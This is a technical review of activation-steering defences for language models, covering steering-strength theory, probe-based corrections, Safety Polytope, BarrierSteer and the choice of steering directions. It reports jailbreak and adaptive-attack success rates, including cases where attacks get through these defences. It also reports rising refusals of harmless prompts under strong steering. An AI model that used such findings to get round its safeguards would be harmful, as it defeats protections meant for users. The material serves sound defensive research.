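Wolf and colleagues expect m to be very small, because language models give most of the probability to a few tokens. A small m helps at moderate strengths, but m only multiplies the last term, while M is in the exponent. Making m ten times smaller therefore extends the useful range of D‖δ‖ by only about 2.3 in this example. If a misplaced bad token gets a larger push than any other token, it eventually becomes the most likely token as the strength increases, however unlikely it was at the start.

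### Whole replies

For replies of up to N tokens, Wolf and colleagues assume that the conditions of the theorem hold at every step. The reply is then good throughout with probability at least 1 − ε if

Dλa > ln(N/ε) + ln((1 − B)/(1 + B))

where B is the unsteered score of the whole reply. (This formula agrees with the proof's factor of ½, not with the main text.) With starting odds of 3 to 1 against and ε = 0.05, Dλa has to exceed 4.1 for a one-token reply and 9.4 for a 200-token reply. The extra strength is modest because N appears inside a logarithm.

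The assumption is much harder to satisfy for a whole reply than for its first token. "Sure" and "Sorry" are easy to label, but no single word in "I would pose as her bank" is unsafe. Whether a token is safe depends on the text before it, so δ has to separate different sets of safe and unsafe tokens at each of the 200 steps. If steering gave each token a 99 percent chance of being safe, given that the earlier ones were safe, the whole reply would be safe only about 13 percent of the time.

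A fixed push that favours "I" over "Sure" won't necessarily favour "can't" over "would" after "I". Wolf and colleagues argue that the first token often determines whether an answer is aligned, contrasting openings such as "Sorry, as an AI I cannot" and "Sure! Here's". This is reasonable for a model whose safety training has taught it to follow "Sorry" with a refusal. But that training then produces the rest of the refusal, and the one-token theorem doesn't guarantee it. A base model, or a chat model under a jailbreak, might write "Sorry for the delay" and continue with the scam.

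### The cost to helpfulness

Steering towards safety can also make a model worse at other tasks. Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question. For questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, they assume that δ acts as random noise, with the values e · uₜ for the different tokens drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Steering is then as likely to raise a wrong answer's probability relative to the correct one's as to lower it.

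For example, suppose each question has two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 90 percent. Suppose also that steering raises the correct answer's log-odds by x on half of the questions and lowers them by x on the other half.

| x | Probability if steering helps | Probability if steering hurts | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 84.5% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 96.1% | 76.8% | 3.6 points |
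| 2 | 98.5% | 54.9% | 13.3 points |

The noise lowers the correct answer's average probability because a probability that starts at 90 percent has more room to fall than to rise. Each doubling of x makes this drop about four times as large. If the correct answer started at 10 percent, the same noise would raise the average by the same amounts.

Theorem 2 gives an upper bound for the general case. If the correct answer starts with probability P, then after steering

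P′ ≤ P / [P + (1 − P) α (1 + β²a²/2)]

where β grows with the size of the noise and α is at most 0.5. To derive it, Wolf and colleagues split the wrong answers into those that gain on the correct answer and those that lose to it. They replace each group's exponentials with one exponential of the group's average, which can only make the total smaller, and keep the terms up to a². The argument requires both groups to contain at least one answer. With T possible answers this happens with probability 1 − 2/T, which is only one half for a four-option question, and the paper covers the other cases by averaging.

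This bound alone doesn't show that helpfulness falls quadratically from the start. With P = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bound is 0.95 at zero steering and drops to 0.9 only when βa reaches about 1.4. At small steering strengths, helpfulness on an individual question usually changes linearly, and it can rise or fall. The quadratic loss appears when these linear gains and losses cancel across many questions.

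Wolf and colleagues tested the noise assumption on questions about international law from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They recorded how steering changed the logits of the top ten tokens relative to the correct answer. The changes were roughly normally distributed, and their spread grew in proportion to the coefficient.

They then measured the probability of the correct answer on that subject and on medical genetics and high school computer science. It was usually highest near zero steering and fell slowly at first. At large coefficients, it approached one quarter when they counted only the options A to D, and almost zero over the full vocabulary. Some of the curves had a plateau around zero instead of a parabola, and the tails looked more like exponential decay than the theorem's slower decline. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems that require whole functions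 as answers, Llama 2 13B Chat's performance also peaked near zero and fell on both sides, though not symmetrically.

The trade-off is therefore favourable at small steering strengths. Near zero, halving the strength halves the gain in safety but cuts the loss of helpfulness to a quarter. Wolf and colleagues note an exception for a model whose score starts close to −1. Its safety hardly improves at first, so it may need enough steering to harm its helpfulness before the benefit appears.

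The noise assumption is also doubtful for the most obvious side effect, which is refusing harmless prompts. A vector that favours refusal makes "I" and "Sorry" more likely on these prompts too, and the increases don't cancel over many questions. The resulting loss is proportional to *a* for small *a*, although it starts out tiny if the model was very unlikely to refuse. A comparison of only the options A to D would miss this loss.

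### Later evidence on the trade-off

Later experiments also found side effects that don't look like random noise. *SteeringControl* (2025), which tested several methods on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reports that success depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and that poor combinations could strongly affect other behaviours.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, studied how steering for another purpose can make a model less safe, the reverse of Wolf and colleagues' trade-off. They steered three chat models on corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, and recorded how often jailbreaks produced unsafe replies.

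| Average attack success | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, with the refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, with a learned direction removed from the vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some effects are much larger than the averages. In the worst case for Llama, attack success rose from 4.7 to 51.2 percent. Noise could account for part of the rise, since it makes rare outcomes more common on average. But Li and colleagues had found earlier that the damage is greater when the steering vector aligns more closely with the refusal direction, which wouldn't happen if noise were the only cause.

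In the last row, Li and Kasneci used an optimiser to find one direction to remove. The goal was to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping the intended behaviour close to the original, without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The steering still worked after the removal, and they conclude that the component that damages safety can be separated from the useful one.

The results show that a safer vector with much the same intended effect exists, which matters in practice. They are weaker evidence that the original vector had two separate parts, because removing a learned direction can also add something new. For example, removing the component of a steering vector (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has a downward component that the original lacked. If the downward direction corresponds to refusal, the removal has added a push towards refusal.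 This may be why attack success in both Qwen models ended up below the level without steering. Li and Kasneci say their objective permits this.

Multiple-choice accuracy can miss some side effects of steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks the length of replies and their cross-entropy, which is low when the unsteered model, given a system prompt asking for aligned behaviour, would have assigned the text a high probability. When steering for compassion, one method, SwFC, lengthened replies from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at coefficients of 4 and above. Two other methods kept them no longer than the aligned baseline. Cross-entropy was usually lowest near the best steering strength, not at zero. This does not show that steering had no side effects, because cross-entropy is lower here for text that resembles an aligned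 model's, so it partly measures whether the steering succeeded.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also argue for an intermediate strength. In their simplified model, steering in this range favours the target tokens but doesn't yet concentrate the probability on a handful of them. The strength at which a token's probability peaks differs between contexts, so one coefficient can be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others. They therefore suggest adapting the strength to each prompt.

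## Steering a state across a learned safety boundary

Steering with a learned safety boundary means fitting the boundary in advance, checking each hidden state against it while the model writes, and moving only the states on the unsafe side. A fixed steering vector can't use a boundary this way because it pushes every state equally.

### The smallest correction

Suppose a probe gives a hidden state the score w · h, and scores above a threshold c count as unsafe. (Here a higher score means less safe, the reverse of the earlier examples.) The task is to find the shortest vector θ that brings the score down to c. Any θ has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles makes θ longer without changing the score, so the shortest θ points along w alone. Solving w · (h + θ) = c gives

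θ = −[(w · h − c) / ‖w‖²] w

if w · h is above c. Otherwise θ is zero. This correction is a projection, because it moves the state to the nearest point on the hyperplane.

If w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and c = 1.5, the state (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, which is 0.5 above c. The correction is −0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.3, −0.4), which moves the state to (1.7, 0.6), where it scores 1.5. A state at (4, 2) scores 4.0 and moves five times as far, while a state at (1, 1) scores 1.4 and doesn't move. Subtracting 0.5w from all three would leave the state at (4, 2) with an unsafe score of 3.5 and would move the state at (1, 1) even though it is already safe.

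Like the labels that Ermellino and colleagues flipped, the probe's new classification is not evidence that the text has become safer. The tanh bound does describe the output, but it depends on the assumption that steering moves the state in a suitable direction.

### One hyperplane per layer

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) apply this projection at many layers for every token a model generates. To steer away from toxic text, they took 30,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used a separate neural classifier to estimate the probability that each was toxic. At each layer, they trained a logistic probe to predict that probability from the hidden state of the comment's last token. The probes were about 90 percent accurate on held-out comments. Similar probes were about 80 percent accurate for negative sentiment and nearly perfect for distinguishing English from Spanish.

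A logistic probe outputs a probability, so the user can set the threshold as a probability p, and c is then ln(p/(1 − p)). Cheng and Amo Alonso used p = 0.005 in their main comparison, which puts c at −5.3. The method therefore moves any state with a predicted chance of toxicity above 0.5%, including many that the probe would classify as harmless.

Ideally, the method would choose the corrections at all layers together, because a change at layer 8 alters every later state. That joint problem has no closed-form solution, so the method computes each layer's correction separately, starting from the state that reaches that layer.

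They tested base versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and corrected every layer from the eighth on. The corrected states' probe scores fell within the requested range, as the formula guarantees. Control over the text was less exact. Lowering the threshold steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even extreme thresholds didn't eliminate them. They take this as a sign that decoding an attribute with a linear probe doesn't ensure exact linear control of it. The steered text remained about as natural as the unsteered model's, as measured by its predictability under another model. They leave tests on capability benchmarks to future work.

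An experiment on switching from English to Spanish tested which layers matter. With all layers from the eighth on corrected, a language classifier gave the continuations an average probability of 0.92 to 0.99 of being Spanish. With only the last layer corrected, the average was 0.40 to 0.45. For Gemma, the average was exactly 0.456 whether the correction was applied at the first layer, at the middle layer, or at all layers before the eighth, which suggests that the unsteered model also scores 0.456. Moving the state across the boundary at the last layer therefore probably had almost no effect on which language the model wrote, even though a change there reaches the logits almost directly and the two languages are easy to separate.

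### Several hyperplanes

One hyperplane may not be enough to separate every kind of harm from safe outputs. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduces Safety Polytope, which counts a state as safe only if it satisfies every inequality in a set of linear inequalities. The safe region is therefore a polytope, and each inequality corresponds to one of its flat faces, or facets.

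Projecting onto each facet in turn can fail, because correcting for one may violate another. Suppose a state must also have a second coordinate of at least 0.8. The state (2, 1) meets this condition, but the corrected state (1.7, 0.6) doesn't. The nearest point that satisfies both inequalities is about (1.43, 0.8). Finding such a point with dozens of facets requires an optimiser.

Safety Polytope corrects a state by taking 100 gradient steps from its original position. The steps reduce a weighted sum of the distance moved, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the entries, and the amount by which the state violates each facet. By that measure of distance, the smallest change that lowers the score of (2, 1) to 1.5 is to the second coordinate alone, which gives (2, 0.375). The smallest correction therefore depends on how one measures length. The 100 steps are not guaranteed to bring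 the state inside the polytope. On Qwen2 1.5B, Chen and colleagues gave a weight of 5,000 to moving deeper into the safe region and 10 to leaving the unsafe side, so the corrections for that model were probably far from minimal.

Chen and colleagues' concept encoder is a layer that multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives 16,384 features. The facets are flat in the space of these features, but the boundary can bend at many places in the original space of hidden states.

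To collect training data, they attacked each model with HarmBench prompts, using the three attack methods that worked best on that model, and recorded the layer 20 state for every token of the replies. If a reply was unsafe, they labelled all its tokens unsafe. Training pushes each safe state to satisfy every facet by some margin, and each unsafe state to violate at least its assigned facet.

The table below gives average attack success over seven attack methods, in percent.

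| | Llama 2 7B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.8 | 47.9 | 14.7 |
| Safety Polytope | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| The same without the encoder | 5.9 | 51.5 | 0.4 |
| Steering with an ordinary neural classifier | 6.5 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
| Writing "Sorry" when the polytope flags a token | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

Only the third row has a boundary made of hyperplanes in the space of hidden states. Steering across it worked on Qwen2, hardly helped on Llama 2 and did slightly worse than no defence on Ministral. The large weight on moving deeper into the safe region may help explain why it worked only on Qwen2.

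The neural classifier in the fourth row detected unsafe states more accurately than the polytope on all three models, with a test accuracy of 97.3 percent on Llama 2 compared with 91.2 percent for the polytope. Yet steering with it had little effect on two of the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that a good defence needs a good geometric model of the space as well as accurate classification. Another possible explanation is that an optimiser can find small changes that lower a neural network's score without altering whatever made the state unsafe, as happens with adversarial images.

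In the last row, the polytope is used only as a detector. It blocked attacks about as well as steering did, but Ministral's accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from 63.4 to 28.5 percent. The polytope must therefore flag many harmless questions. With steering, Ministral's accuracy was 63.3 percent, so moving the flagged states evidently left most multiple-choice answers unchanged. Steering changed the other two models' MMLU accuracy by at most 0.1 points. On MT-Bench, which rates open-ended conversation out of 10, steering raised scores for Llama 2 and Ministral but lowered Qwen2's from 6.0 to 5.5.

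These figures leave out an attack that adapts its prompts to the model, which Chen and colleagues used only for testing. Steering reduced this attack's success rate from 60 to 2 percent on Llama 2 and from 100 to 14 percent on Ministral, but on Qwen2 it still succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues also report that steered Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack. Because gibberish counts as a successful defence, Ministral's low rate partly overstates how well the steering worked.

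### How many facets, and of what shape

Chen and colleagues found that defence stopped improving at about 20 to 30 facets, and that many facets were rarely active during training. They also compared the facets with 14 categories of harm and found that some had specialised, for instance in sexual content or bullying, although training used only the labels safe and unsafe.

A July 2026 follow-up by Uehara, Imai and colleagues, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, suggests that most of the facets are unnecessary. They trained a separate set of facets for each category. With random starting directions, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25 on Qwen2 1.5B, but for categories such as violence, extra facets mostly duplicated existing ones. They then replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each state from a small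 number of active features. With those features, two facets worked best for 12 of the 13 categories with a result on Qwen3.5 9B, and accuracy ranged from 0.95 to 0.99.

The finding that two planes suffice is weaker than it looks. The number came from grouping the unsafe states into clusters and maximising a score for how distinct the clusters are. That score isn't defined for a single cluster, so the procedure could not have produced an answer of one plane. On the smaller Qwen2, using fewer planes also lowered average accuracy from 0.88 to 0.87, and accuracy for child abuse from 0.93 to 0.83.

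Uehara and colleagues also propose replacing flat facets with cones. Each cone has a tip, an axis and a learned opening angle, and only points inside it count as unsafe. A flat facet counts every point beyond it as unsafe, however far off to the side. At an opening angle of 90 degrees, measured from the axis, the cone becomes an ordinary half-space. Initializing the axis from the autoencoder's clusters improved the cone in 12 of 13 categories but did little for flat facets. They interpret this as evidence that cones fit the unsafe clusters better. However, the cone's best average accuracy on Qwen3.5 9B was 0.967, slightly below the flat facets' average of 0.970 in their results.

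These tests all measure classification of new texts from the same dataset, without steering. The boundary's shape could matter more for steering, because the shortest way out of a cone is usually sideways through its surface, while the shortest way back across a flat facet is perpendicular to it.

### Curved boundaries

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a boundary that can curve freely and avoids the 100 gradient steps. Its method, BarrierSteer, learns a function b(h) that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The function is a five-layer neural network trained on token states from layer 20, where each state again takes the label of the whole reply.

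The correction comes from control theory, where engineers use control barrier functions to keep a robot or vehicle within safe limits. The rule is that b may fall only at a rate proportional to its current value:

rate of change of b ≥ −αb

Near the boundary, b is small, so it may fall only slowly, and once b is negative, beyond the boundary, it has to rise. A system that obeys this rule in continuous time never leaves the safe region if it starts there. If it starts outside, the violation shrinks exponentially.

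To apply the rule to text, Tran and colleagues treat the states at successive tokens as positions of a moving object. Let d be the step from the previous token's state to the current one, hₜ, and let g be the gradient of b at hₜ, the direction in which b rises fastest. For a single barrier, the smallest change that satisfies the rule gives

h′ = hₜ + [max(0, −(g · d + αb)) / ‖g‖²] g

This correction has the same form as the projection, with g in place of w, but it limits the change from one token to the next instead of placing the state on the safe side. For the earlier hyperplane, b = 1.5 − w · h, and the paper's main experiments use α = 0.01. With these values, if the previous state was (1, 1), with a score of 1.4, the correction moves (2, 1) to about (1.64, 0.52), which scores 1.395 and is safe. If the previous state was (2, 1.5), with a score of 2.4, the score has already fallen to 2.0,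 so the method leaves (2, 1) on the unsafe side.

To enforce several barriers together, they combine them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so if B is at least zero, every bₖ is too. According to Tran and colleagues' theorem, the update satisfies the rule for B, so a state inside the combined safe region tends to stay there and a state outside approaches it exponentially. At α = 0.01, a violation would shrink by about 1 percent per token, taking about 230 tokens to fall to a tenth of its original size. The theorem assumes that the state moves smoothly by the chosen step, which Tran and colleagues treat only as a local approximation. In practice, the model computes each new state from a newly chosen token. They acknowledge that the guarantee applies to hidden states, not text, and depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended meaning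 of safety.

The evaluation of BarrierSteer used 80 harmful behaviours from HarmBench that were not among the 320 used for training. Each cell gives three rates in percent, in this order: without a defence, with Safety Polytope, and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Model refuses harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 28 / 33 / 32 |
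| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 20 / 16 / 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 42 / 39 / 43 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 28 / 29 / 29 |

The nine known attacks almost never succeed against BarrierSteer, but its training data included examples of all of them. The adaptive attack, which was not in that data, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma, though the rate varied widely between runs. Most models lost little capability. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, but Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. Three other steering methods lowered it to about the same level, and making BarrierSteer ten times weaker didn't restore it, so the cause may be something in the set-up that all four methods share.

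Stronger steering has clearer drawbacks. On Qwen2, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the adaptive attack's success rate to 13 percent, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29 to 60 percent. At α = 1, the model refused 77 percent of harmless prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 56 to 38 percent.

Safety Polytope does much worse here than in its original evaluation, where it cut the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama 2 to 2 percent. Tran and colleagues attribute BarrierSteer's lead to its curved boundary. The data split could also explain part of the gap between the two evaluations. Chen and colleagues held out attack prompts rather than whole behaviours, so they probably tested on harmful requests that also appeared in training. They also tuned their settings for each model.

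A more direct test suggests that a curved boundary helps but isn't essential. Tran and colleagues trained one neural barrier for each of 14 categories of harm in another dataset, WildGuardMix. Without steering, Qwen2 gave harmful replies to 22.8 percent of the test prompts. Combining the 14 barriers reduced this to 0.9 percent, and combining 14 linear probes in the same way reduced it to 2.9 percent. A single neural barrier, trained on one category, reduced the rate across all categories to 4.7 percent on average. The barriers are therefore not specific to their categories, and may partly detect whether the model is about to comply.

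The closed-form update is also much faster. On Qwen2, it added 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for Safety Polytope. For a 200-token reply with every token steered, the added time is about half a second instead of 38 seconds.

### The nearer centroid

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) describes a steering method that doesn't require training a classifier. The researchers had two language models rate both the reasoning and the final answers of reasoning models on 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. For each principle, they averaged the states of the safe cases into one centroid and those of the unsafe cases into another. During generation, the method pushes a state in the direction from the unsafe centroid to the safe one, but only if the state is nearer the unsafe centroid.

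This test has the same flat boundary as Sim and Park's centroid score, halfway between the two centroids and at right angles to the mean difference. On the graph paper, the centroids are (2, 5) and (2, 2), so the boundary is the horizontal line at 3.5. The method would push the safe dot at (0, 3), which is below the line, but not the unsafe dot at (4, 4), which is above it.

Li and colleagues built the centroids from a pool of 41,000 prompts and steered three open reasoning models, with these reductions in the number of unsafe outputs:

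| Model | 2,000 held-out prompts | 2,000 prompts from other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 10.8% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 41.9% | 39.8% |
| MiMo 7B RL-Zero | 30.5% | 48.0% |

Of the three models, the 7B DeepSeek model best balanced safety and capability, keeping 97.7 percent of its average accuracy on three capability benchmarks. More than half of the unsafe outputs remained in every case. These counts include unsafe reasoning that precedes a safe answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the attack success rates above. The reductions were about as large on prompts from unfamiliar datasets as on held-out prompts, which fits Sim and Park's finding that centroid scores lose little on new data.

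### Between the classifier's score and the text

LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the score that the probe gives the edited state at that layer and token. Cheng and Amo Alonso also prove that the guarantee would extend to the text if, for every possible state at that layer, the probe's score equaled the score a judge would give the text that the rest of the model produces from that state. They say this condition rarely holds in practice. To meet it, a linear probe would have to match the combined effect of all the remaining layers and the judge, even for states that no real prompt produces.

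One problem is how the training states are labeled. If a model replies "I would pose as her bank" and goes on to describe the scam, Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer both train on the state at "I" as an unsafe example. That may help, because this state can carry information about what comes next. But the same rule also labels every harmless phrase in a long unsafe reply as unsafe. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their probes only on the last token of finished texts, but their method applies them to every token of unfinished ones. Attack success rates are measured on whole replies, so they can't show how much damage either mismatch does.

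Another explanation is that an edited state may be unlike anything in the training data, which can make the classifier's score meaningless. The accurate neural classifier that steered badly and Ministral's incoherent replies both fit this explanation, though neither proves it. Cheng and Amo Alonso found a clearer case when they steered Gemma towards Spanish on unfamiliar kinds of text. The average probability of Spanish fell from 0.91 on familiar text to 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on code, and Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probe had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so moving a state away from English was probably enough for the probe to classify it as Spanish. Steering could likewise move a state away from the unsafe examples without moving it towards a sensible refusal. Scoring the edited states with a second probe, trained on different texts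 and not used for steering, would test this explanation directly.

Later layers can also undo or distort a correction. Safety Polytope and BarrierSteer edit layer 20, which is followed by 12 more layers in Llama 2 7B. The English-to-Spanish experiment gives indirect evidence of this problem. Correcting only the middle layer raised the probability of Spanish to 0.78 on Llama 3 but only 0.57 on Mistral, while correcting repeatedly from the eighth layer on raised both to 0.99. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* criticises existing methods for ignoring how a change propagates through the layers. It proposes approximating each layer with a linear function near the current state, then using these approximations to choose corrections that bring later states to a chosen target.

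Steering can also take effect too late. These methods edit the states of the tokens the model is writing, so the model can still attend to the request through the prompt's unedited states. Cheng and Amo Alonso found that steering worked less well when a prompt already had the unwanted attribute. Gemma often needed several tokens to switch languages, and in one example it wrote more than a dozen English words first. They recommend using the method to keep text out of an unwanted region, not to bring it back. For the request to trick the grandmother, a delay of several tokens could be enough for the model to write "Sure, here's a message", and later corrections would have to counteract an opening that makes the scam more likely.

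## Why the best separating direction is often not the best steering direction

LiSeCo moves an unsafe hidden state along the probe's weight vector because that is the shortest way to change the probe's score. But it may be a poor way to change the property the probe detects. Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when they used classifiers to find where in the brain a signal comes from.

### Filters and patterns

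Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurement channels. The first channel records a brain signal s plus a strong distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal s exactly, so the best classifier has the weights w = (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although only the first channel contains the signal. In another example from the same paper, a channel whose average is the same in both classes gets twice the weight of the channel that differs, because it helps to cancel noise. A surgeon who used large weights to decide where to cut could therefore remove the wrong tissue.

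Haufe and colleagues call such weights a filter because they extract a signal from the data. A pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. Here, if s rises by 1, x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same, so the pattern is (1, 0).

A probe is a filter, but a steering vector is added to the hidden state, so it should resemble a pattern. Suppose we add the filter (1, −1) to the data to strengthen the signal. The classifier's output rises by 2, as intended, but x₂ falls by 1. The new data can only be explained by a signal s that is 2 higher and a heartbeat d that is 1 lower, so adding the filter has also changed the distractor.

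Haufe and colleagues also show how to turn a filter into a pattern:

a = Σₕw / Var(w · h)

Here Σₕ is the covariance of all the data, regardless of class, and the denominator is the variance of the filter's output. For the two channels, the formula gives (1, 0) however strong the heartbeat is, provided the heartbeat doesn't vary with the signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses the formula to map which parts of the cortex contributed to a classifier's decisions.

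### Deriving the Fisher direction

Write Δ for the mean difference and Σ for the covariance within the classes. Along a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w · Δ, and the variance within each class is wᵀΣw. The best direction in Fisher's sense maximises the square of d':

d'² = (w · Δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

To find it, switch to coordinates in which each class has the same spread in every direction. With v = Σ^(1/2)w, the ratio becomes

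d'² = (v · Σ^(−1/2)Δ)² / ‖v‖²

For a given length of v, this is largest when v points along Σ^(−1/2)Δ. Converting back gives w = Σ^(−1/2)v, which is Σ⁻¹Δ up to scale. This is the Fisher direction. Its pattern is the mean difference, because if a share π of the cases is safe, then Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, and so

ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δ = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ] Δ

For example, suppose the mean difference Δ between safe and unsafe states is (2, 0.2), and the two coordinates vary independently within each class, with variances of 1 and 0.01. Then Σ⁻¹Δ = (2/1, 0.2/0.01) = (2, 20), or about (0.10, 0.995) when scaled to length one. The second coordinate barely differs between the classes, but it also varies very little within them. The class means are two standard deviations apart in both coordinates, so the two are equally informative.

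Adding a constant λ to both variances before inverting Σ gives directions between the Fisher direction and the mean difference:

| λ | Direction | AUROC, if the classes are normally distributed | Movement along the mean difference per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (0.10, 0.995) | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | (0.19, 0.98) | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| infinite (mean difference) | (0.995, 0.10) | 0.92 | 1.00 |

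The Fisher direction separates the classes best, but a unit push along it moves the state only 0.2 units along the mean difference. A push of 0.4 units is enough to raise the average unsafe state to the probe score of the average safe one. This push changes the first coordinate by 0.04, where the class means differ by 2, and the second by 0.4, where they differ by 0.2. The resulting state has a typical safe score, but few real states of either class resemble it.

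This doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better, because the algebra doesn't describe how the model's output depends on h. If the log-odds of "I" against "Sure" rise in proportion to the first coordinate, a unit push along the mean difference has ten times the effect of one along the Fisher direction, and the ratio is reversed if they rise in proportion to the second. If the later layers detected safety as accurately as a linear function can, they would use the Fisher filter, and a push along the Fisher direction would have the largest effect for its length. Only experiments can show which case is closer to real models.

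### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker ran such experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Because they had fewer texts than dimensions, they too added a constant to the variances before inverting Σ:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

They tested the directions given by 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. They also tested the mean difference itself. Their results apply to this family of directions, but a logistic probe trained on few texts can point outside it.

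The main concepts were truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the texts were Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words, such as "great", against eight negative ones.

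A direction can seem to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the next-token probabilities with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they set the level to the side effect of a fixed push along the mean difference.

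In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the answer margin only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. When the side-effect limit was varied from a quarter to four times its original value, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every case.

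A simple calculation accounts for much of this if we assume that the output responds only to the part of the push along the mean difference. Near the best probe, the direction's cosine with the mean difference is 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. At λ = τ, the predicted effect is therefore about a third of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness and about 60 percent for sentiment. The calculation correctly predicted the strongest region of the family in all six cases, but at λ = τ it overestimated the steering effect for truthfulness in Llama and Qwen and underestimated it in the other four cases.

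### Matching the texts

In the first experiment on sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (99 to 111 percent of its effect). An intermediate direction, chosen on one half of the held-out reviews, steered 27 to 56 percent better on the other half. But Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the directions to the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". For truthfulness, the steering prompt had an extra instruction. They then repeated the experiment with the same texts for fitting and steering. The table shows the effect of steering at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

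| | Different texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100 | 54 |

With matched texts, the results for sentiment looked much more like those for truthfulness. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen. In all six cases, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction was.

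Gemma's result for truthfulness changed the opposite way, and a direction close to the best probe now steered better than the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker attribute a similar gain for an intermediate direction to the mean difference becoming weaker, since its own effect fell by two thirds when they removed the instruction. That may be right, but it makes using the mean difference a less reliable rule than testing the best probe before using it.

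### Other layers and other models

The main experiments used one layer in each model, about 44 percent of the way up. Sadeghi and Becker repeated them at ten depths, with fewer directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the near-best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the near-best probes were. In 55 of these, the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no steering effect.

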